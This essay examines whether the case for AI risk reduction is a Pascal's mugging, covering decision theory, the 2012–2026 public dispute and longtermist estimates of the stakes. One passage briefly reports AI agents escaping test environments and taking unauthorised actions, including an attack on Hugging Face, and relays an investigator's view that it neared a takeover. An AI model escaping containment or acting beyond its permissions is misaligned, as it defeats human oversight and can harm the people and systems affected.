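# Whether arguments for AI risk reduction amount to a Pascal's mugging

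## What is a Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for money and backs the request with an outlandish promise or threat. The listener thinks the claim is almost certainly false, but the stakes are so large that anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability seems bound to pay. Some critics of efforts to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) call the case for those efforts a Pascal's mugging. They say its advocates multiply a tiny probability of disaster by enormous stakes, and so call for money and work on almost no evidence. This charge is hard to assess without knowing the features of a Pascal's mugging, because a demand can have some of them and lack others.

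### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The puzzle depends on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson use the example of a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet's expected value is half of $10 minus half of $1, or $4.50, and declining it is worth nothing, so someone who cares only about the money, and values each dollar equally, should take it. People make a rougher version of this calculation when they decide whether to carry an umbrella. Someone who always picks the act with the highest expected value is an expected-value maximiser.

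The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal applied this reasoning to religious belief. On the usual reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, while everything else a person could gain or lose is finite. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so Pascal concluded that a rational person must wager for God, however unlikely God's existence is.

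Some philosophers object to Pascal's wager by denying that an infinite reward makes sense. Others point out that there are many possible gods, including some who would reward the people Pascal's God would not. Believers and nonbelievers could then both receive an infinite reward, so the calculation gives no guidance. Pascal's mugging keeps the tiny probability but replaces the infinite reward with a finite one, which makes both objections much harder to use.

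### Yudkowsky's five dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he does not get it, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are the mathematician Donald Knuth's shorthand for repeated exponentiation:

- 3^3 is an ordinary power, 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which comes to 7,625,597,484,987.
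- 3^^^3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below it, 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

A fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation in the same way. Even the three-arrow number has far more digits than the known universe has atoms (roughly 10^80).

Yudkowsky chose such numbers because they are short to describe. He was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that sets a hypothesis's prior probability (its probability before any evidence) by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the prior. Suppose that adding one more arrow to the threat lengthens the program by ten bits, which divides the prior by 2^10, or 1,024. Going from two arrows to three raises the number of victims from under eight trillion to a tower of exponents nearly eight trillion levels high. The number of victims grows so much faster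 than the prior shrinks that the lower prior makes no practical difference.

Yudkowsky grants that the magic powers need a long program, so their prior probability is far smaller than the plain English phrase suggests. But even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give roughly 3^^^^3. One could repair the prior by also penalising hypotheses that need a great deal of computing time or memory. Yudkowsky called this a hack, because the same penalty would favour the idea that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which would take much less computation than real galaxies.

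Rival possibilities are a weaker objection here than rival gods were to Pascal's wager. Perhaps paying would provoke the killing instead of preventing it. But with finite numbers, the two possibilities cancel out only if they balance exactly, and any difference between them, however small, settles the decision once it is multiplied by 3^^^^3. A commenter under the post asked why refusing should make the deaths any more likely than paying would. Another answered that the stranger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance alone would predict. That evidence is weak, but on this arithmetic it is enough to favor paying.

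A person would dismiss the stranger, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow this calculation would have no other judgment to check the result against, so a joker could divert it from everything else it was doing. He would also have refused to pay, but he admitted that he could not state his criterion for refusing, and he left the problem open.

### Bostrom's wallet

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a short dialogue with modest numbers and a reward in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its value the next day, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value, or 20,000 livres. Pascal replies that his estimate was for the smaller offer, and that the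 man is much less likely to keep this one.

The mugger then claims magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will also honour any promise he makes that night, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal's credence, or subjective probability, is one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be an even trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal 100 expected happy days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

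The story involves no infinite values, and Pascal reasons correctly by his own rule. He values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, sets no upper limit on their total value, and is not averse to risk. If he made a mistake, it was that, before hearing the size of the prize, he named a single probability for every promise the mugger might make.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who only gives odds that shrink as the promise grows. For a promise of x days of bliss he offers 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)), which keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day however large x becomes. The mugger then introduces his boss, who claims that for every offer of x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same. The expected total now grows without limit, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion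 because the story is so silly. He can escape again by adding a factor of 2^x to the denominator of his formula. But when the mugger asks what reason he has for the new formula, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, Pascal has none. He can always find odds that protect him, but only by choosing his beliefs to fit the conclusion he wants.

A bare sum shows the mechanism without any wizardry. A stranger asks for five dollars to save 10^30 lives, and the listener thinks there is a 10^-20 chance that paying will work:

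10^-20 × 10^30 = 10^10

That is ten billion expected lives for five dollars. Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that one malaria charity prevents a child's death for every $3,710 it receives, so five dollars there saves a little over a thousandth of a life in expectation. The stranger's offer has more than seven trillion times that expected value. Yet somebody who had accepted a new offer of this kind every second since the Big Bang would have had less than half a percent chance of seeing even one succeed. If the listener lowers his estimate of the probability to 10^-30, the stranger can raise his promise to 10^40 lives and keep the expected value the same.

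### Fanaticism, and the trouble with refusing

Philosophers call the general view behind these verdicts fanaticism. It holds that a large enough good is better to pursue than a modest certain one, however small the probability of getting it. The word is a technical label, and some serious philosophers accept the view. Wilkinson states it with two lotteries, one that gives a value v for certain and another that gives a value V with a tiny probability ε and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism holds that for every v and every ε above zero, some finite V makes the second lottery better. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit must agree, because the second lottery has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than v/ε. The issue can arise without a mugger. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life for certain with bednets or fund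 research that has a minuscule chance of one day making infinitely many happy lives possible.

Almost everyone would refuse to pay the mugger, but it is hard to find a general rule that justifies refusing. Wilkinson shows why with an argument he credits to Nicholas Beckstead. A 0.999999 chance of saving ten billion lives looks better than saving one life for certain. Reducing the chance of success by another millionth of its value also looks better if success would save enough additional lives, and so does each reduction after that. If each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. After about 46 million such trades, the chance of success has fallen to 10^-20, and the choice resembles the mugger's offer. To refuse it, one must deny that "better than" is transitive, or hold that at some point no number of extra lives could make up for losing a millionth of the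 remaining chance. Treating probabilities below some cut-off as zero implies the second, and it is difficult to say why the cut-off should not be slightly higher or lower.

Wilkinson concedes that a reader may find such a break in the chain easier to accept than fanaticism, and he relies more on other arguments. He is also wary of the intuition that paying is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. That is a fair reason to distrust quick reactions to small probabilities, though 1% is far larger than 10^-20. The dispute remains open. Christian Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends the middle position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

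The mugger's offer may look foolish for some reason other than its low probability. Hájek and Jackson describe a case from the philosopher Kaczmarek in which a warlord holds a medicine that could save millions of people. In exchange for your wallet, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but many people would still think it reasonable to hand over the wallet. It is unclear whether any probability cut-off would separate this case from the mugger's in the right way. One obvious difference is that you know what snow is and can consult weather records.

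### Stakes, baseline risk and the chance of making the difference

In the phrase "a tiny probability of a huge outcome", "probability" can refer to either of two quantities, which can differ by many orders of magnitude. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does anything further. The chance of making the difference is the amount by which a particular act or programme lowers that probability. An act's expected benefit is the chance of making the difference multiplied by the stakes, which are the value that would be lost or gained. For human extinction, some writers count every life that might ever follow, which makes the stakes astronomically large.

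In Yudkowsky's story, the baseline risk and the chance of making the difference are nearly equal. The baseline risk is the probability that the stranger really can and will kill 3^^^^3 people, and if he is honest, paying him five dollars removes almost all of it. In other cases the two can be very different. Suppose 20,000 people live below a weak levee, and there is a 10% chance of a flood this winter that would kill them all. One volunteer who spends a night stacking sandbags might cut that risk to 9.999%. The baseline risk is high, but the volunteer's chance of making the difference is only 1 in 100,000. The expected benefit is still a fifth of a life, which most people would think well worth a night's work.

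The baseline risk is not a factor in that multiplication, but it limits the result, because nobody can remove more risk than exists. If the danger has a probability of 10^-20, any effort against it has at most a 10^-20 chance of mattering. A high baseline risk does not guarantee a high chance of making the difference, because a likely danger may still be impossible to reduce. That chance also depends on whose effort is counted. A single volunteer barely changes the odds of the flood, while the whole crew might halve them.

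### What could make a demand a mugging

Large stakes alone do not make a demand a Pascal's mugging, since a dam inspector's call for repairs can also involve large stakes. The cases above suggest four features that could make a demand a mugging, and a demand may have only some of them.

- The probability is minute. Bostrom's Pascal gives the promise one chance in 10 quadrillion, and in Yudkowsky's version the figure is far smaller still. It matters whether the small number is the baseline risk or the chance of making the difference, as the volunteer on the levee shows.
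- There is no independent evidence. The listener has only the stranger's word and whatever the stranger's manner suggests. The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue offers his pale face and black clothes as proof that he comes from the "Seventh Dimension". The warlord's offer, by contrast, turns on something that a meteorologist could estimate without asking her.
- The speaker can inflate the stakes at will. Whatever odds the listener names, the mugger answers with a bigger number, at no cost to himself and with no new information about the world. A warlord with a fixed stock of medicine cannot do that.
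- Equally good rival demands exist. Hájek and Jackson observe that if the mugger deserves the wallet, so does any passer-by, who might also turn out to have secret powers and a generous nature, or might bring down years of misery on anyone who pays. Hiller and Hasan build their own solution on this point. Pascal may discount the mugger's offer, they argue, if there are many other rewards of the same size, which nobody happens to have mentioned, that he might receive for keeping his wallet. Their reply works only where the possibilities on each side really are symmetrical, and evidence that favours one side would break the tie.

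## Who has called the case for reducing AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

Holden Karnofsky made the charge in May 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was writing about one small charity, the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. In an earlier post on GiveWell's blog, GiveWell (2010), the author had called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed them off, but did not think the Institute was a good place for a donor's money.

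### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute expected someone to build a machine far more intelligent than any human. The machine would reshape the world to maximise its "utility function", the quantity it was built to pursue. The Institute wanted to work out in advance how to make that function "Friendly", or compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky (2012) raised three objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

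- Friendliness theory would not make such a machine safe. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster on switching the machine on at over 90%.
- The Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides what to do with it. Karnofsky thought that a general AI could be a "tool" in the same way, while the Institute assumed it would be an "agent" that carries out its own plans.
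- The scenario needed too many specific things to happen, including a sudden jump to general AI. He gave odds of more than 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He concluded that the Institute's work would probably have no effect, and that if it did have one, it would raise the risk of extinction. He also doubted the organisation itself, which had few impressive endorsements and few ways of testing its own competence. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and said the complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

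Karnofsky raised Pascal's mugging only near the end of his post, under the heading "But if there's even a chance …". Supporters had often told him that the Institute's goal was so important that it deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and pointed to two earlier posts explaining why he rejected it. He added that the Institute's most prominent figures, including Yudkowsky, rejected it too.

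Karnofsky reports two versions of the supporters' argument. In one, a donor should give if there is "even an infinitesimal chance" that the Institute is right about the danger. In the other, the tiny number is the probability of success. The first probability is close to the baseline risk, while the second depends on the chance of making the difference, so a critic could reasonably accept one and reject the other.

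Karnofsky's charge was aimed narrowly at an argument that excused a weak organisation from answering his other objections. He thought the Institute's particular scenario was highly unlikely, but his odds of "over 90%" against it leave room for a probability of several percent, far above one in 10 quadrillion. He also called reducing the risk of human extinction a relatively promising cause, and suggested that interested donors put money aside for better organisations.

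Karnofsky's views on AI changed over the next few years. He later recalled that most of the Institute's supporters he had met based their case on an infinitesimal chance, and that he had long thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with them (Karnofsky 2016).

The computer scientist Nick Szabo made a different complaint in the summer of 2012, under the name "Pascal's scams". He argued that when someone gives a tiny probability for a strange catastrophe, the number usually reflects "low or poor evidence rather than being a lottery with well-defined odds". A lottery's odds can be calculated from the number of tickets, but nobody can calculate the odds of a speculative disaster that way, so multiplying them by anything gives a spurious result. Szabo confirmed in the comments that he meant "singularitarians", people who expect AI to transform the world suddenly. He did not think sceptics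 were obliged to either refute a half-plausible catastrophe or pay to prevent it.

### The dispute of 2015

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, brought the charge to a general audience. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the available money and time. Matthews attended its conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. The headline of his report, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), ended with "I came away … worried."

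Matthews had expected talk of malaria nets and farm animals, but AI dominated the weekend. When he raised doubts, people commonly told him that even "a very, very, very small likelihood of us decreasing AI risk" would outweigh global poverty, because it slightly raises the odds that 10^52 future people will exist. Ball (2021) later reposted this answer in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*. Matthews replied that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything" and compared the argument to a demand from a wizard.

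The figure of 10^52 is Bostrom's estimate of how many lives there could be if humanity settled other star systems and learned to run minds on computers. He gave it a 1% chance of being correct. He then said that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs multiply to 10^30, ten billion times more, but the error doesn't change his conclusion.

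Matthews thought that the probabilities in such calculations were "literally just made up". A $1,000 gift to MIRI might cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 10^-17, which would save 10^35 lives in expectation if 10^52 lives are at stake. Or it might cut the chance by only about 10^-65, which would save a ten-trillionth of a life in expectation and be a poor use of $1,000. The argument required someone to tell these two cases apart, and he did not believe that anyone understood the risk well enough to do so.

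He also worried that more AI research might bring the feared disaster closer, and that the movement's interests seemed to reflect its members' own. In his account, computer science majors had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) put this charge at the centre of its summary.

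In *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015), Ryan Carey mainly objected that Matthews had attacked an argument MIRI had disowned years before. Matthews had also questioned whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence was enough to dominate humans, whether AI might remain a tool, and what "friendly" could mean for a machine. Carey thought these doubts were too weak to justify such low probabilities as Matthews used. He saw them as reasons for uncertainty, which should put an estimate nearer 50% than 10^-50.

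That reply is fair about the baseline risk. A person who is unsure whether a bridge is sound can't reasonably give it a 10^-50 chance of falling. But Matthews used his tiny numbers to describe what $1,000 would achieve, and someone could be quite unsure whether AI is dangerous while being fairly sure that one more donation won't change the outcome. Carey addresses this point more directly with his other comparison, which likens AI work to campaigning in an election. He borrowed it from Robert Wiblin, an effective altruist who had spoken at the conference.

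The best-known reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, wrote that Alexander expressed effective altruists' frustration "most eloquently and persuasively". Alexander counted the zeros in the smaller of Matthews's two figures, read it as 10^-66, and told a story to show how small that is. A researcher is about to start up an unfriendly superintelligence when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite hits him in mid-air, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then falls on his body, reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second week running.

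Alexander gave each event rough odds:

| Event | Alexander's odds |
|---|---|
| Tornado, in a given second | 10^-12 |
| Meteorite | 10^-16 |
| Terrorist bomb | 10^-15 |
| Trump against Sanders | 10^-4 |
| Tied election | 10^-2 |
| Two lottery wins | 10^-16 |

Multiplied together, they come to 10^-65. Anyone who gives a donation a 10^-66 chance of helping is therefore saying it is ten times less likely to help than this whole sequence is to happen. Nobody is that confident about AI research. Alexander thought Matthews had started from a feeling that such charities were not much good and then added zeros until the result matched that feeling.

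The story rules out 10^-66, but it does not show that 10^-17 is right. A gift that cut the risk by 10^-30 would still save 10^22 lives in expectation, so an estimate can be far from Matthews's figure and still support giving. Alexander took this as a strength of Bostrom's argument, since only absurdly small numbers defeat it. Matthews saw it as the problem, because if every believable estimate gives the same answer, the choice of estimate makes no difference and the figure of 10^52 lives alone determines the result. Alexander agreed that arguments of this kind are philosophically shaky, but said that the AI risk movement neither depended on them nor used them very often.

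His last example was less careful, because it compared a baseline risk with the effect of a donation. He pointed out that the yearly chance of a giant asteroid striking the Earth is far higher than 10^-66, the figure for the donation, so Matthews would have to worry about asteroids even if he dismissed AI.

In November 2015 *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian 2015), brought the same sums to a much larger readership. It reported him as arguing that, however improbable extinction is, its consequences are "near-infinitely bad", so even the tiniest step against it is nearly infinitely valuable. It repeated the figure of a billionth of a billionth of one per cent, and added that Bostrom believed his work "could dwarf the moral importance of anything else." The word "near-infinitely" made a finite sum sound closer to Pascal's original wager than it was. Readers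 new to Bostrom would not have known that he had written the 2009 dialogue about the wallet.

The following month, Wiblin tried to end the argument by writing that most people who work on AI safety think their chance of affecting the outcome is small but ordinary. He gave an illustrative calculation to support this, and argued that critics who disagreed should dispute the numbers instead of calling the work a Pascal's mugging.

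One reader objected that Bostrom-style arguments made up most of what he had heard in favour of the cause, often in person. He added that any group can answer a good objection to its main argument by pointing to three other arguments it had not mentioned. Another reader quoted the New Yorker profile to show that the public was still hearing this version. A third reported that Bostrom denied having put the argument to the journalist in that way, and someone then traced the calculation to one of Bostrom's papers.

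Wiblin was right that refuting the weakest argument for a cause does not refute the cause, but his critics had not invented the weak argument they criticized. Karnofsky had heard it from donors in 2012, Matthews heard it at a conference in 2015, and Bostrom had published the calculation behind it.

### From a tiny number to an invented one

By 2026 people inside the AI companies were publicly giving probabilities that were far from tiny. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, published in September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds that AI will "kill all humans" within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said 70% unless governments regulate or companies slow down together. Critics can no longer answer such people by saying that they are multiplying 10^-17 by 10^52, and have to argue instead that the 10% is wrong, that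 it has no basis, or that the people who state it have a motive.

All of those responses appeared that month. President Trump called the warnings "a hoax". The editors of National Review suspected that the leading companies wanted regulation because it would entrench them. A columnist, in Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts When No One Knows*, complained of a "rationalist" subculture that spends its time imagining extinction events "about which no one really has any idea". He did not mention Pascal, but his complaint is close to what Szabo had said fourteen years earlier. He did not dismiss the danger, and accepted that AI agents often do things that their programmers neither predicted nor wanted.

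Two pieces from the same weeks mention Pascal, though neither writer uses his name to make a claim about numbers. Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, appeared on the technology blog Techdirt, which labels its posts with joking department names. This one was "from the Pascal's-AI-wager dept". The label sounds mocking, but Moody mainly objects to the word "rogue", because it treats software as a person. He describes three cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He also reports, without disputing it, the view of Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's investigators, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

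A reviewer in The New Republic was more hostile. In August 2026 he reviewed *The God Test*, in which the journalist Robert Wright presents AI as the outcome of a direction built into evolution. The review opens with Denis Diderot's reply to Pascal, that an imam could argue the same way for Islam. It then discusses "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who failed to help create it. The reviewer calls Wright's account of evolution "mostly hokum", arguing that simple organisms still flourish and that nothing pushes life towards intelligence. He also compares belief in a coming machine god to religion. A reader could accept all of these arguments and still think that badly controlled software might kill a great many people.

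Matthews had already said in 2015 that the numbers were "literally just made up". But he was objecting to figures for the effect of a $1,000 gift, while the critics of 2026 doubted the catastrophe itself.

In April 2026 Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong in 2015. He explained that he had trusted mainstream institutions to notice anything important and had disliked anything that seemed futuristic. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which pays for AI safety research, so he has a conflict of interest, though he was also giving up a position that had made him well known. He retracted his dismissal of the technology and of the people who took it seriously, but he did not defend multiplying 10^52 by a made-up probability.

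### Four charges under one name

At least four separate complaints have gone by the name of Pascal's mugging, or come close enough to be mistaken for it.

| Charge | What the critic objects to | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Minute probability | The catastrophe is too unlikely to be worth acting on. | Few critics with a figure in hand. It is mostly supporters who grant it for the sake of argument, as Karnofsky found. |
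| Minute influence | One more gift or researcher barely changes the odds. | Matthews in 2015; Karnofsky, who thought the Institute would most likely have no effect. |
| Ungrounded numbers | Nobody has evidence for the probabilities. | Szabo; Matthews in 2015; Talking Points Memo, without the label. |
| Stakes used to silence debate | The size of the prize takes the place of an answer to objections. | Karnofsky; Matthews in 2015. |

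It is surprising that the top row is empty, because the original thought experiment depends on a tiny probability. Among these critics, only Trump, by using the word "hoax", implied that the danger is close to zero, and he gave neither a figure nor an argument about expected value.

Defenders of AI work have mostly answered the charge of minute influence by saying that it applies to nearly every large undertaking. *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, a response to a video about estimating the value of research, points out that each dollar added to a big project with a single goal raises the chance of success only slightly. The writer would accept the comparison with Pascal only if someone gave humanity's whole route to safety a tiny probability and then used the payoff to "shut down further discussion". Karnofsky's donors came close to meeting both conditions,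 because they granted that the Institute's arguments might be weak and asked for the money anyway.

High estimates of the danger, such as Hubinger's 10%, do little to answer the objection that efforts to reduce it have only a minute effect. One reader of Matthews's retraction admitted that he too had been badly wrong about how fast AI would progress, but he still saw no strong evidence that safety researchers had reduced the risk. He suspected that companies would have done much of the same work for commercial reasons.

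Yudkowsky came to regret inventing the term "Pascal's mugging." He complained that people had started using it for the feeling of being mugged they get when someone describes a charity with very high stakes, whether or not anyone thinks the probability is low.

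## How large are the stakes said to be, and does the case need them?

Estimates of how many lives an AI catastrophe could destroy range from about eight billion, everyone now alive, to 10^52 or more. The larger figures include people who do not exist yet. Most people who use them accept some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral consideration today, or the main one. Critics who complain that the argument rests entirely on the size of the stakes have these larger figures in mind, so it matters how people arrive at them and whether the case for reducing AI risk holds without them.

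### From one planet to 10^52 lives

Bostrom set out the argument in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article that disputes his conclusion, reports that he told risk-neutral utilitarians who want to maximize total welfare to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* began with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse, because only extinction ends a history that might last another billion years. Bostrom then estimated in three steps how many lives that history could hold.

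- **Earth alone: 10^16 lives.** The planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.
- **Human settlement of space: 10^32 lives.** Humans spread to every galaxy they could ever reach. One star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. Bostrom grants that these inputs are debatable, but says that an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect so large a result.
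- **Digital minds: 10^52 lives.** A computer simulation of a human brain counts as a person. Advanced machinery around a single star performs 10^42 operations a second, and a brain needs 10^17, so each star can run 10^25 minds at once. Over five billion years, and with the roughly 10^19 stars that the previous step implies, this comes to about 10^54 years of experience.

The last step alone multiplies the total by 10^20 and depends on both an unsettled question in the philosophy of mind and engineering that nobody has done.

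Bostrom's argument also depends on his stated moral assumptions that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Someone who thinks we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people will reject the last assumption, and with it nearly all of the value of the 10^52 lives. Someone who thinks total value has an upper limit will also reject nearly all of that value, because they deny that two similar lives always have twice the value of one.

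### Bostrom's sum, done again

Bostrom's best-known calculation lies behind the argument that Matthews heard in 2015. In powers of ten, it goes like this:

- Expected lives at stake, given a 1% chance that 10^52 is correct: 10^52 × 10^-2 = 10^50
- The cut in risk, a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point: 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20
- Expected lives saved: 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30

The paper's printed total, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is only 10^20, which would be correct for a risk reduction of 10^-30. Bostrom's more modest calculation for Earth alone is correct, since a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point multiplied by 10^16 lives is a hundred million lives.

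The mistake understates his case, which may be why it has attracted little attention. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes the sum as printed and objects to the conclusion that we should give up enormous benefits to people now for a project with around a 10^-30 chance of success, which he takes to mean any chance, however small. Tarsney thinks a person may take such a long shot but does not have to. The corrected arithmetic makes the conclusion he rejects more extreme, since cutting the risk by just 10^-41 would now match saving a billion lives for certain.

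Bostrom treated the conclusion more carefully than his readers sometimes have. He introduces it with "one might consequently argue", and in a note he warns of unresolved problems with extremely small chances, citing his own dialogue about the mugger. He recommends a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

A sceptic might doubt that the future will be very large. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that a credence of one in 10^16 that there will be 10^56 people still yields 10^40 expected people. The arithmetic is right, but the size of the stakes now depends on a tiny, poorly grounded probability of a vast number, as in a Pascal's mugging. This holds regardless of how likely the catastrophe is or whether we can prevent it, so someone who puts the risk from AI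 at 10% could still be making an argument of this kind.

### What a hundred dollars buys

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, also observe that the largest scenario to which a person gives any credence tends to determine the expected number of future people. A 0.01% credence that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives by itself, so the person's other credences hardly affect the total. They believe any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, but they don't want the case to rest on "tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios", so they also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14. The restricted estimate assumes ten billion people a century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with no space settlement and no digital minds.

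They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, deliberately below the 1% to 10% that they report as typical of expert judgment. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. On these assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk by at least 1% of 0.1%, or 10^-5, which is 10^-12 for each $100.

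For comparison, they put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life. They give similar estimates for strengthening health systems against pandemics and for finding the remaining large asteroids. The table shows expected lives saved per $100. The last column applies the same cuts in risk to the eight billion people alive now.

| Spending | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 | Eight billion alive now |
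|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 0.008 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 0.0000016 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 0.000000002 |
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Even on the restricted estimate, AI work does 4,000 times as much good as malaria nets. Pandemic preparedness falls just short of nets on that estimate and would overtake them in a slightly larger future, while asteroid detection needs a future roughly 800 times as large. (The last column is unfair to pandemic preparedness, which would also save people from outbreaks that fall well short of extinction.)

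The size of the future doesn't affect how the three extinction risks compare. AI beats pandemic preparedness by 5,000 to 1 in every column, because the number of lives multiplies both estimates equally. Astronomical stakes can put work on extinction above malaria nets, but AI's place above other extinction risks depends entirely on the 0.1% and the 1%. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such figures for AI. Surveys of researchers support the 0.1%, while the 1% is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate.

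### Thorstad's corrections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count and that their value can be added together. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that the usual estimates of the stakes are still far too high, because they treat the future as something we either lose now or keep in full.

Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves a hundred million lives. This holds only if the cut adds a 10^-8 chance that humanity survives for a full billion years. To have even that chance, humanity would need to keep its existential risk below about two in a million per century. Longtermists often put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. So a cut that looks tiny may require an enormous improvement in safety, repeated by generations over whom we have almost no influence.

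The same point can be put as a formula. If v people live in each century and a constant risk r of extinction hangs over every century, the expected number of future lives is v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20%, that is four times v, because humanity can expect to complete only four more centuries. How long the Earth stays habitable then hardly matters. Thorstad recalculates the leading estimates on this basis:

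| Scenario | Lives if nothing goes wrong | Risk 20% a century | Risk 1% | Risk 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, a billion people (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Earth, ten billion people (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Milky Way, no digital minds (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

Bostrom's 10^16 falls to four billion, half the number of people alive today. The Milky Way row still looks astronomical, but only because Thorstad generously spreads the galaxy's population evenly over time. Humanity could not fill the galaxy in four centuries, so at a 20% risk the true figure would be far lower.

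He tests the effect on a well-known estimate for biosecurity, in which $250 billion of spending lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms. In one version of that estimate, saving a year of life costs $18 to $50. If the background risk is 20% a century and the spending reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. His benchmark for good global health charities is about $100.

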